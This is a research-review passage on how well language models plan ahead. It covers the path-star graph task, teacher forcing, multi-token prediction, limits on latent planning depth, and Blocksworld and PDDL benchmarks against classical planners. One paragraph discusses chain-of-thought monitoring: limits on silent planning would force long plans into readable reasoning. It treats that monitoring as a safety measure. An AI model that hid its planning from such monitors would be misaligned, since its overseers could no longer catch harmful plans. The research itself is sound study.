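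These results show that GPT-4 Turbo could write useful subgoals and did not get the same benefit from the standard prompt, but they do not show that it planned in low-level steps when it wasn't told to write subgoals. It may have had suitable subgoals but lost track of them as the record grew, in which case writing them down helped as a reminder. Under the standard prompt, the model also had to give a single action, so it had no occasion to state a subgoal.

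Subgoals help more on some tasks than on others. On HiAgent's task of moving objects between rooms, the success rate stayed at 50%. *HODAgent* (2026), which combines task decomposition with better memory and visual input, raised success from 49.3% to 58.3% on navigation but only from 34.3% to 35.0% on ALFRED, a set of household tasks. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the fixed order of operations in long ALFRED tasks, such as slicing, heating and carrying, which leaves little for a general decomposition to add.

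### Do models prefer low-level steps?

These studies measure how well models perform at a level the experimenters chose, or how finely models divide a plan when a prompt asks for one. None of them measures a preference for low-level steps. A model could be equally good at both levels and still habitually choose the lower one.

Studies of agents that can either click through a program or call a ready-made tool come closer to such a test. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) cites a finding that even strong models call tools on only 36.3% of tasks in the benchmark OSWorld-MCP. The benchmark's paper, *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), found that tools made most models more accurate and reduced the number of steps. But the benchmark includes tasks for which no tool is useful, so a low rate of tool use is not necessarily a mistake. *The Tool Illusion* (2026) adds that large tool collections and poorly made tools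 can increase cost and the number of actions.

*CIPO* (Li, Wan et al., 2026) comes closest to testing preference. Its agents could call either a single tool or a "skill", which runs several tools in sequence, such as listing a folder and then reading a file from it. In a pilot analysis, the skill was the better choice in 37% of the states examined, the single tool was better in 21%, and the two were about equally good in the remaining 42%.

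Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did not follow this pattern after ordinary training, whether they had only imitated successful examples or had also learned by reinforcement. The researchers then trained them by comparing the two levels directly. They returned to a state where a model had chosen one level, substituted the other, let the model finish the task, and rewarded the level that led to the better result. The average success rate was 36.5%, compared with 29.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning with the same kind of skills.

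Ordinary training therefore did not teach these models when to use each level. It is less clear whether they had a general bias toward single tools, because the training examples had already shaped their choices. Skills are also fixed routines, so they differ from subgoals, which are states that an agent can reach in different ways.

The same method could test for a preference in models without this training. Starting from many different states, the experimenters would run the task to the end several times with the model forced to begin with a low-level step, and several times with it forced to begin with a subgoal. They would then let the model choose, varying the order and wording of the options and keeping their costs equal. The most informative states would be those where both options succeed equally often, because a model that nearly always chose the low-level step there would have a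 preference for it. Choosing the low-level step only where it worked better would be a sound choice.

The program that carries out the subgoals would have to be reliable, since otherwise a model would have good reason to avoid them. The experiment would also need a version without a list of options, because in the apple task a model might choose "the apple is hot" from a list even if it would never have thought of that subgoal itself.

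## How can training teach a model to avoid planning?

The thesis is that training causes short-sighted planning. Testing this by retraining a large commercial model would be very expensive, so researchers train smaller models on artificial problems, where they know exactly what the training data reward. The clearest case is the path-star task, which Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to require as little planning as possible.

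### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node with several arms of equal length. The goal is the last node of one arm, and the model has to write the path from the start to the goal. Take a graph with two arms of three nodes each:

- 5 → 2 → 8 → 4
- 5 → 7 → 1 → 9

The model does not see the arms laid out like this. It receives the connections (edges) in random order, followed by the start and the goal:

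`1 9 | 5 2 | 8 4 | 7 1 | 5 7 | 2 8 / 5 9`

The correct answer is 5, 7, 1, 9. The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 2 or to 7, and nothing about those two nodes themselves shows which is right. The easiest method is to work backward from node 9, since 9 comes after 1, 1 comes after 7, and 7 is next to the start. The numbers change from graph to graph, so memorizing old answers doesn't help.

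Arms of two nodes would make the task too easy, because the correct first node would be the one just before the goal, and a model could find it with a single lookup.

### How teacher forcing removes the need to look ahead

Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, which means that they predict each token from the correct earlier tokens and not from their own output. In the example, training tries to raise the sum

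log *P*(7 | *G*) + log *P*(1 | *G*, 7) + log *P*(9 | *G*, 7, 1),

where *G* stands for the edges, the start and the goal. The start node is omitted because the model can copy it from the prompt.

| Node to predict | Answer so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Choose between 2 and 7 by finding out which arm leads to 9 |
| 1 | 5, 7 | Find the edge that begins with 7 and copy its other end |
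| 9 | 5, 7, 1 | Find the edge that begins with 1 and copy its other end |

One simple copying rule therefore predicts every node after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat because the model, like the horse, picks up its answers from the teacher. Once a model has learned the rule, the last two terms of the sum are close to zero, their highest possible value, so they provide almost no further training signal. The first term stays at log ½, the result of guessing between two arms.

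The lost terms could have helped, since a model that had to work out node 1 from the goal would need to learn little more to work out node 7. Once the model has the copying rule, only the first node can still train it to trace an arm, and only when it gets every lookup in the chain right. If a model could perform any of |*C*| operations at each of *l* steps, it might have to try about |*C*|^*l* combinations to find the right one. With ten operations, that means 1,000 combinations for three steps and 10 billion for ten.

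Bachmann and Nagarajan prove a result of this kind, but one of the exceptions they list fits their own task. Every step on a path-star graph uses the same lookup, so a model inclined to repeat one operation would have only |*C*| possibilities to try. The proof therefore makes the failure plausible, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### Tests of the Clever Hans cheat

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs at a time: a small transformer, the older pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which has a different architecture. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs. All three did about as well as choosing an arm at random, so their accuracy was roughly one divided by the number of arms. The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large under three kinds of training.

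| Arms | Nodes per arm | Random choice | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 19 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 4 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 4 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

A direct test for the cheat gave each model a random first node and let it continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, every model followed that node's arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not the arm led to the goal.

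Teacherless training removes the cheat by replacing the earlier nodes of the answer with meaningless placeholders, so the model must predict the whole path from the graph alone. GPT-2 Large then solved most of the smaller graphs. It learned the last nodes of the path first, which suggests that it worked backward from the goal. The network and the graphs were the same, so this is strong evidence that the original training method caused the failure. But the small transformer succeeded only on the simplest graphs and Mamba on none, usually because they could not fit even the training examples.

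Reversing the path also solved the problem. If the model writes 9 first, the next node is the only one that leads to 9, and the model can write the rest of the path back to the start by copying.

In another test, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy, and still did no better than guessing. The cheat therefore seems to hurt training by using up the signal from the later nodes, rather than by drawing the model away from a solution it would otherwise find. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also reports chance-level results and the same difficulty with the first node on its own.

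On path-star graphs, the mistake comes at the first step. A small transformer given the correct first node almost always completed the path, even on very long arms. This failure differs from the better-known problem of accumulating errors, where a model that gets each token wrong 1% of the time makes at least one mistake in 87% of 200-token answers.

The copying rule also differs from most shortcuts, which still work on new examples of the same kind. It predicts the later nodes of any new path-star graph, but only if it is given the first one, which the model has to predict on its own when in use.

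Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect the problem extends beyond graphs. In a novel, a conflict may come first, then a backstory that explains it, and then a resolution. The writer has to settle the backstory before writing the conflict. A model in training can predict the resolution from the backstory it has just read, so it may never learn that the author planned them together. They did not test this idea or train any very large models.

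### Is the copying rule really to blame?

In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure with 2 million graphs and then changed the task one feature at a time. An ordinary language model learned the task in every run when the start and goal were stated before the graph and each arm's edges were kept together and in order, but it failed when the edges were shuffled again. A model can solve the ordered version by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal, without tracing the arm.

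Part of the problem was overfitting. Each graph appeared with only one goal, so a model could base its answer on an accidental feature of the graph. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with different goals. A larger encoder-only model, in which every token can use information from every other token, then learned the shuffled task in at least 10 of 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five. Ordinary language models, in which each token can use information only from earlier tokens, still failed. Frydenlund also proved that these models can represent a correct solution, so the difficulty is in learning it.

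A year later, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got ordinary language models to learn the shuffled task as well. The models trained on a constant supply of new graphs, with the start and goal stated first. That was not enough by itself, even for graphs with nine nodes, but each of the following changes made some graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing stretches of the correct answer during training
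- having the model rank all the coming nodes in order, and not just predict the next one
- training on arms with side branches and testing on plain ones
- placing the goal anywhere along an arm
- mixing arms of different lengths

A model can still use the copying rule in full when the goal moves or the arm lengths vary, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund argues that all five changes work by giving the model easier versions of the same problem. In the example, if the goal is sometimes 1 instead of 9, the correct first node is just before the goal. A model can learn to find that node with a single lookup, then extend the search by one step. In the original task, all arms have the same length and the goal is always at the end, so no easier versions appear.

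Frydenlund also questions whether the task tests planning. In one experiment, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm before it gave its answer. It could name the first node listed but failed to find the last node of the same arm, even though this required no choice between arms. Only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Frydenlund concludes that the difficult part is rebuilding an arm from shuffled edges, not planning. But a planner also follows an arm to its end to find out where a first step leads. The experiment therefore shows which part of lookahead the model fails to learn, but is less convincing as evidence that the task needs no lookahead.

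All of these methods stopped working as the arms became longer or more numerous. Still, Frydenlund makes a good case against extending the result to planning in general. If such small changes to the data prevent the failure, it should be much less severe in models trained on natural text, which contains easy and hard versions of many problems.

### Predicting several tokens at once

Another way to provide easier versions is to change what the model predicts. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts the next *k* tokens at every position, using a separate output layer for each. The training loss for a text of *T* tokens averages over all of them:

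*L* = −(1/*T*) Σₜ (1/*k*) Σₘ log *p*ₘ(*x*ₜ₊ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ), for *m* = 1 to *k*.

With *k* = 1, this is ordinary next-token prediction. With *k* = 2, a model at node 5 in the example must predict both 7 and 1. Node 1 is just before the goal, so the model can find it with one lookup and then find 7 with just one more.

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested multi-token prediction on graphs with two paths of five nodes. With half a million training examples, predicting one extra token during training raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. At test time, the model wrote one token at a time as usual.

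They then used a tree that branches at every node along the path, so that no node has a single successor to copy. Next-token training now improved with more data, as expected without the cheat, but multi-token training did better in most settings. Multi-token training also raised accuracy on two other puzzles, from 60.3% to 64.9% on Countdown, which involves combining given numbers to reach a target, and from 10.4% to 87.5% on 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. The modest gain on Countdown suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the task.

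Huang, Zhou and colleagues explain the results by mathematically analyzing a two-layer network. Learning to predict the second token trains the first layer to find the goal, and the second layer can then find the node before it. The analysis covers only graphs with one node between the start and the goal, a case that Bachmann and Nagarajan consider easy for ordinary training. It therefore describes a weaker learner than the models people use, although a larger network showed similar attention patterns.

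Leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 already use a form of multi-token prediction, so results for pure next-token training may not apply to them. However, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that several objectives of this kind made models worse at predicting the next token.

### How many steps can a model learn to plan silently?

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) removed both the copying rule and the easier versions of the problem. Their models had to name only the first node on the path, and each model trained on arms of a single length. The number of planning steps is the number of nodes per arm, so the example above has three. The models had to plan latently because they could write nothing before their answer.

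The equal arms make the results easy to interpret. If the arms differed in length or shape, a model might guess the right one from a feature near the start. Here every neighbor of the start has the same number of connections and leads to an arm of the same length, and both the node numbers and the edge order are random. Only the full chain of edges connects the right neighbor to the goal, so a model that does better than chance must have used it. In Blocksworld, by contrast, simple local rules can earn a good score.

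To compare graphs with different numbers of arms, *k*, Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*).

Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two arms but 0.67 with ten.

The model usually learned in two stages. It first learned the local rule of naming any neighbor of the start node, which raised its accuracy to chance. It then either jumped abruptly to nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorize the training graphs. When it memorized, its training error kept falling, but its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

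| Model | Training examples | Most steps learned |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10,000 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10,000 | 4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2,000 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | None (three solved examples in the prompt) | 7 |

GPT-4o therefore got only two steps further than the small transformer, despite being enormously larger. Making the small transformer deeper or wider did not get it past three steps. Larger models did do much better on graphs with many arms. The small transformer could not solve graphs with ten arms at any depth, while Qwen2.5 7B solved them at three steps.

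These limits are less exact than the table suggests. A model gets credit for a depth if it clearly beats chance with at least one of the five arm counts tested. At five steps, Qwen3 32B was nearly perfect with four and five arms but scored no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten arms but not with four. Since four arms should be no harder than five, whether a model learns the strategy in a given training run probably depends partly on luck, and repeated runs might get further. GPT-4o was also trained on only 100 examples, though Xu and colleagues report that more data did not raise the limit for the open models.

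Models could use a strategy on deeper graphs than they could learn it on. Those trained on graphs with five steps still beat chance on graphs with up to eight, but models trained on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. When a model failed on deeper graphs, it often named a node on the correct arm that was not next to the start, as if it had traced the path backward and stopped too soon. These errors made up 95% of Qwen2.5 7B's mistakes.

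In a control experiment, the researchers trained models to write out the path from the goal back to the first node. After only about 20 training updates, all the Qwen models solved graphs with 20 steps almost perfectly, so the task is easy for a model that can write down each step. But the training examples showed the models which steps to write, so the control does not test whether they would have discovered the method themselves.

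The researchers also turned some of this written reasoning back into latent planning. They removed the written steps one at a time during training, and the small transformer learned to plan six steps without writing them out on graphs with two arms. With three or more arms, it still could not plan more than three steps.

Xu and colleagues see the limit as encouraging for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read a model's reasoning to catch harmful plans. If a model cannot plan far ahead silently, it has to write out long plans, which a monitor can then read. This argument depends on ordinary training resembling their experiment, in which the model never sees an easier version of the problem.

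### Training on a mixture of depths

Small models can learn much deeper latent search when their training includes shallow problems. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer transformers to output the next node on a path through a graph, and varied how many steps the model had to look ahead to choose the right one.

In randomly generated graphs, most problems required a lookahead of only one or two, and deeper problems were exponentially rarer. A model trained on these graphs did badly even at a lookahead of five, although its training data included some problems that deep. So training can also make a model short-sighted by seldom requiring it to look further ahead, even if there is no cheat to learn.

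The researchers then built a balanced training set in which every lookahead up to 20 appeared equally often and common heuristics were useless. The model trained on it was nearly perfect at all of those lookaheads. Another model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing deeper.

An analysis of the network's activations suggests how six layers can search so far. For each node, the model stores which nodes are reachable from it, and each layer combines these records. If one node can reach a second in four steps, and the second can reach a third in four steps, the next layer can record that the first reaches the third in eight. The search distance can therefore double with each layer.

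The limits in Xu and colleagues' experiments are therefore unlikely to come from the transformer architecture alone. They attribute the difference to the mixture of depths, which lets a model learn a short search first and then extend it. But Saparov and colleagues also used 883 million training examples, compared with 100,000 for Xu and colleagues' small transformer, and their network let every token draw on every other. Frydenlund's success with mixed arm lengths is useful extra evidence because it came from ordinary language models.

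Even with mixed depths, Saparov and colleagues found that larger graphs were harder to learn and that adding parameters did not help. Letting the model write out its search made the task easier to learn, but the model still struggled with larger graphs.

### Reusing patterns from training

A model that trains on 12-step problems and fails on 15-step ones has not learned to search in general, and may instead be reusing pieces of computation from its training problems. Dziri, Lu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of language models that are now several generations old. They broke problems such as multiplying long numbers into graphs of elementary steps and checked whether parts of each graph had occurred in the training problems. Parts that led to correct answers had occurred more often in training than parts that led to wrong ones.

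They concluded that the models were matching subgraphs (familiar pieces of a calculation) without having a general method for the whole. The evidence fits that account but does not establish it, because more practice on the pieces that are common in training would also help a model that was learning the general method.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching more strictly. Two fragments are interchangeable if they have led to the same results wherever they appeared in the same context during training. Suppose "Anna's mother" and "Ben's aunt" are the same person. After seeing enough questions answered identically for both, a model can swap one phrase for the other in a new question. A model that relies on such swaps can answer a new question if they turn it into one from its training data, but otherwise it has no basis for an answer. For simple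 two-step problems, the amount of data needed to cover every question this way grows at least as fast as the square of the number of items.

On this view, the most important feature of a planning test is how its problems differ from those used in training. A model may handle unfamiliar places well but longer routes badly.

### New maps and longer paths

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested these two kinds of novelty separately. They trained small transformers to find shortest paths on grid maps with some connections blocked. Given a start and an end point, the model had to write the whole route as a series of compass directions, with no reasoning beforehand. They first trained it on random walks on all the maps, which taught it how the points connected, and then on shortest paths from only one map.

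The model found the shortest path on the other maps more than 90% of the time when the paths were no longer than those in training. It had seen random walks on those maps but no shortest paths, so it could not have been reciting routes. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model learned a rule such as moving to a neighboring point closer to the destination. Such a rule could work on many maps without much lookahead, so success on a new map is weak evidence of planning.

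The model did much worse on longer paths, even on the map it had trained on. One possible reason is that a longer path has more places to go wrong. To test this, the researchers split each long path into two halves of a familiar length and had the model solve each half separately.

| | Paths of 21–30 moves | Paths of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the whole path | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Solves a single half | 92.0% | 89.3% |
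| Solves both halves separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Solves the whole path when it can solve both halves | 81.1% | 58.9% |

The model solved only 53% of the longest paths, but would have solved nearly 80% if it could reliably join two halves. Most of the decline comes from paths whose halves it could solve separately. The random walks were longer than any of the shortest paths in training, so the model was at least used to long sequences. It apparently learned to find a route of a certain length, but not to keep applying the same method for longer.

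Adding paths of 32 or 34 moves, as only about 1% of the training data, raised the model's success rate on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Paths of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and paths of 80 moves made the results worse. As with the mixed-depth graphs, the model could extend its method when the training data included problems slightly harder than those it could already solve.

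The variety of problems mattered more than the variety of solutions. With the same small amount of data, a model trained on one solution to each of many problems succeeded on 94% of tests on new maps, compared with 82% for a model trained on up to 32 solutions to each of fewer problems. Agents that learn from recorded examples may therefore gain less than expected from many good solutions to the same few tasks.

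Reinforcement learning did not remove the limit on path length. Rewarding the model only when it produced a valid shortest path kept it from overfitting during long training, but the model never did better than the best one trained on correct examples. Generating ten answers and keeping the shortest raised the success rate at every length, but the rate still fell as the paths grew.

Reinforcement learning may have had little room to improve the model because the researchers could already supply perfect answers to imitate. Tong and colleagues note that reinforcement learning helps most when good answers are hard to produce but easy to check. The model also gave its answer directly, so there was no written reasoning to improve. The result is therefore weak evidence about reasoning models, which can learn through reinforcement to write out the intermediate steps that these small transformers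 had to compute internally.

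## How well do the strongest models plan long action sequences?

Commercial models train on far more varied text than those small transformers did and can reason at length before they answer, so how well they write long plans is a separate question.

### The verdict of 2023

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Marquez and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early test. GPT-4, the best model tested, wrote valid plans for only about 12% of problems on average.

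That average appears to cover four sets of problems. In ordinary Blocksworld, with three to five blocks, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 problems when the prompt described them in everyday language and included one solved example. It solved 75 when the prompt used PDDL. In Logistics, where trucks and airplanes deliver packages, it solved 28 of 200. The researchers also gave 50 people one Blocksworld problem each; 39 found a valid plan, and 35 found an optimal one.

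The other two sets were versions of Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but renames its actions and facts. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and the fact that the hand is empty becomes "harmony". In the other, random strings replace the names. Drew McDermott introduced this kind of renaming at the 1998 planning competition to check that planners did not depend on particular domains. The renaming makes no difference to a classical planner, but GPT-4 solved only 26 of 600 problems with the misleading words and 12 of 600 with random strings. When the prompt's example spelled out the state before and after every action, GPT-4 still solved only 54 problems with the misleading words.

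Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching rather than reasoning. Their analysis of its failures suggests that many had little to do with a short horizon. They rechecked the Blocksworld plans under relaxed rules, in which actions have no preconditions and never make a fact false. Actions then cannot block or undo one another, so a plan fails only if it omits an action that produces part of the goal. About 39% of the plans still failed, and omitting such an action is a more basic mistake than not looking ahead.

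Subbarao Kambhampati, who co-wrote the 2023 study, developed the argument with other colleagues in a 2024 position paper. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their position as the view that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own, because they have no internal model of the world, but can help other programs to plan. The 2023 study gives some support to the second claim. A classical planner that repairs flawed plans needed an average of 8.9 search steps in Blocksworld when it started from GPT-4's plan, and 15.8 when it started without a plan.

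### Larger problems and stronger competitors

Corrêa and colleagues tested whether the earlier conclusion still held for later models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Many are also far larger than the earlier problems. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 actions, while the new ones have up to 477 blocks and can take more than 1,000 actions.

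Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a separate program checked its plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each problem. The table compares the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, with two of the language models. It shows how many of the 45 problems in each domain they solved. In the "renamed" columns, random strings replace all the names.

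| Domain | Task | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, renamed | GPT-5 | GPT-5, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Rebuild towers of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile | Paint a pattern on floor tiles with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Take elevator passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
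| Rovers | Collect samples and images on a planet | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot produce correct plans on their own. Performance improved quickly, from none of the 360 problems solved by GPT-3.5 to 20 by GPT-4.1 and 205 by GPT-5. The choice of model also seems to matter more than how people use it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared four models in 1,800 runs, and success varied more between models than between prompting strategies or agent designs.

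Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead over the classical planner Scorpion Maidu depends on two domains, Childsnack and Spanner. Without them, Scorpion Maidu would lead by 181 problems to 156. Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well in domains with repetitive action patterns, including these two. The classical planners also run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds, whereas the language models need large clusters of specialized chips. But companies have released stronger models since this test, so its scores are best read as a minimum for current models.

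### What happens when the names change

With random names in place of familiar ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 problems, down from 245. GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-4.1 from 20 to 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, therefore depended much less on familiar words than the older models did.

Recognizing the domains behind the random names explains little of Gemini's success. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their rules alone, so it may have used solutions from its training. But it never recognized the other four domains, and in each group it solved a net seven fewer problems with random names than with the real ones. Differences of a few problems may be chance, because each model had only one attempt. In Transport, for example, Gemini solved four more problems with random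 names.

Random strings may be a fairly easy disguise for a model that reasons at length. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B on 300 Blocksworld puzzles with four blocks. It solved 96% with the ordinary names and 35% with the misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld. With 14 other sets of names, accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%.

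The model did worst when the new names suggested another coherent activity, such as planting and harvesting, and better when the names were unrelated. With random strings, it recognized Blocksworld and translated the problem back, using about 2,000 reasoning tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other names. Gemini might therefore have solved fewer problems if Corrêa and colleagues had used misleading words.

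Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi measured the effect of renaming in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026). They gave Qwen 2.5 72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, each time with a larger share of the names of facts and actions replaced by meaningless tokens.

| Share of names replaced | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
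| 100% | 40.0% |

Renaming did not change the shortest plans, so it must have caused any real decline. With only 40 problems, the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals, 52% to 80% for the original names and 26% to 55% for the fully renamed problems, overlap slightly. The result is also limited to an older model that was not trained to reason at length, and to problems that need at most 12 actions. It shows that wording can affect planning, but it does not contradict the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

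None of these experiments measures how far ahead a model looks. If the actions are renamed, a planner that always starts by taking every block down has to work out which action removes a block. It can then apply the same rule without looking any further ahead than before.

### The shortest plans in Blocksworld

Plan quality says more about foresight, because a short-sighted planner often reaches the goal by a detour. Bohnet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, measured how often Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plan. They built Blocksworld problems in which a formula gives that length. The planner has to dig certain goal blocks out of their towers and stack them on each other. If *d*(*b*) is the number of blocks on top of goal block *b*, and there are *n* goal blocks, the shortest plan has

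*C* = Σ 2*d*(*b*) + 2(*n* − 1)

actions, where the sum covers all the goal blocks. In one of the easiest problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks lie on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16. Moving these ten blocks to the table takes 20 actions, and moving block 3 takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22.

The researchers made the problems harder in four ways:

| Problem set | What makes it harder | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest possible plans | Longest of these |
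|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High Towers | Taller towers, with one block to dig out | 48 | 13 | 13 | 619 actions |
| Harvest | More towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 766 actions |
| Interleaved Harvest | More towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 788 actions |
| Grand Challenge | Taller towers, more towers and more goal blocks | 33 | 16 | 16 | 536 actions |

The 766-action plan put 104 goal blocks into one tower without a wasted move. Bohnet and colleagues describe the model as switching from perfect plans to complete failure as the problems grow, which is true of High Towers and the Grand Challenge but not of Harvest, where 5 of the 14 valid plans were longer than necessary. One had 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. The paper's main text also gives a success rate of about 58% for both versions of Harvest, but its detailed results come to 33% and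 36%.

The comparison with classical planners is less impressive than it looks, because the planners had a limit of 60 seconds. Within that limit, a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved only one of these problems in total, and LAMA, which accepts any valid plan, solved 5 of the 43 in Harvest. With 30 minutes per problem, LAMA solved 28 of the 45 Blocksworld problems in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. They also consider classical planners far better in general at finding shortest plans.

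To test whether the model was relying on prior knowledge of blocks, Bohnet and colleagues rewrote the problems as changes to a graph. The table became a root node, each tower became a chain of nodes leading from it, and the hand became a node that can hold one other node. The result resembles the path-star graph. The model found valid plans for 14 High Towers problems, 13 Harvest problems and 14 Grand Challenge problems, nearly as many as before. It failed some easy problems in this form but solved others that it had failed in the Blocksworld form, including one that takes 1,284 actions. This is good evidence that it could work from the rules as given.

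However, these problems require little foresight, because a fixed rule produces the shortest plan. The planner takes the goal blocks in the order they must be stacked in the goal tower. For each block, it moves everything above the block to the table and then puts the block in place. In the standard sets, no tower contains two goal blocks, so clearing one goal block never interferes with another.

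The model's reasoning looks much like this rule. A summary of its reasoning on the easy problem lists the blocks above block 3 and block 16, then four stages: clear block 3, clear block 16, pick up block 3, and stack it on block 16. The individual actions come after these stages, so the model did not work purely in low-level steps on this problem. It also used about 47 reasoning tokens per action in the shortest plan, regardless of problem size. A model that compared many alternatives would probably need more tokens per action as the number of alternatives grew. Bohnet and colleagues think the model tracks how the state changes, but they "cannot rule out just repetitive pattern application".

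### Why the interleaved problems matter

In Interleaved Harvest, the planner must take two blocks from each tower, alternating between towers. The order of its first actions affects the length of the plan. For example, suppose block A is on B and block C is on D, and the goal is a tower of A, C, B and D from bottom to top.

- The shortest plan has eight actions. It puts A on the table, C on A, B on C, and D on B.
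- A planner that takes both towers apart before it starts building puts C on the table first and needs ten actions.
- A planner that goes for the nearest part of the goal puts C straight onto A, since both are clear. But A is still on top of B, so it has to undo this move and needs twelve actions.

The last plan contains the same mistake that the short-sighted planner makes in the three-block problem. The standard version of Harvest has no such trap.

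Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest plan for 21% of the Harvest problems and 10% of the interleaved ones, although it found valid plans about equally often. A planner that follows a local rule would produce this pattern, because in the interleaved problems it would still reach the goal but no longer by the shortest route. The percentages represent only 9 and 5 plans, so the difference could be chance. The difference is clearer among valid plans, where 9 of 14 were as short as possible in Harvest and only 5 of 18 in the interleaved version.

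The extra length also suggests that the model follows a rule of putting goal blocks on the table before moving them to the tower. This wastes two actions per block, so doing it with both goal blocks wastes up to four actions per tower. In 12 of the 13 valid plans that were too long, the model wasted between 2.5 and 3.9 actions per tower. That fits the rule, though one would have to read the plans to be sure.

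The model did not always fall back on this habit. It found the shortest plan, 788 actions long, for a problem with 72 towers and 144 goal blocks. However, a planner could also avoid wasted actions without deep lookahead, by fetching the goal blocks in the order the tower needs them and putting only the first one on the table. The interleaved problems can therefore expose a poor local rule, but solving them is not proof of searching ahead.

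### How a short-sighted planner can write 1,729 actions

The longest plan that Corrêa and colleagues report has 1,729 actions. GPT-5 wrote it for a problem in Miconic, the elevator domain, where the largest problems have 470 passengers. The elevator can go to any floor, let a passenger in and let a passenger out, and there is no limit on how many passengers it can carry. A planner can solve every such problem by repeating four steps:

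1. Go to the floor where the next passenger is waiting.
2. Let the passenger in.
3. Go to the passenger's destination.
4. Let the passenger out.

In the elevator problem, delivering one passenger never makes it harder to deliver another, so the planner can handle passengers one at a time. For 470 passengers, this method produces a plan of up to 1,880 actions. A planner that looks further ahead would produce a shorter plan by having the elevator pick up several passengers on the way.

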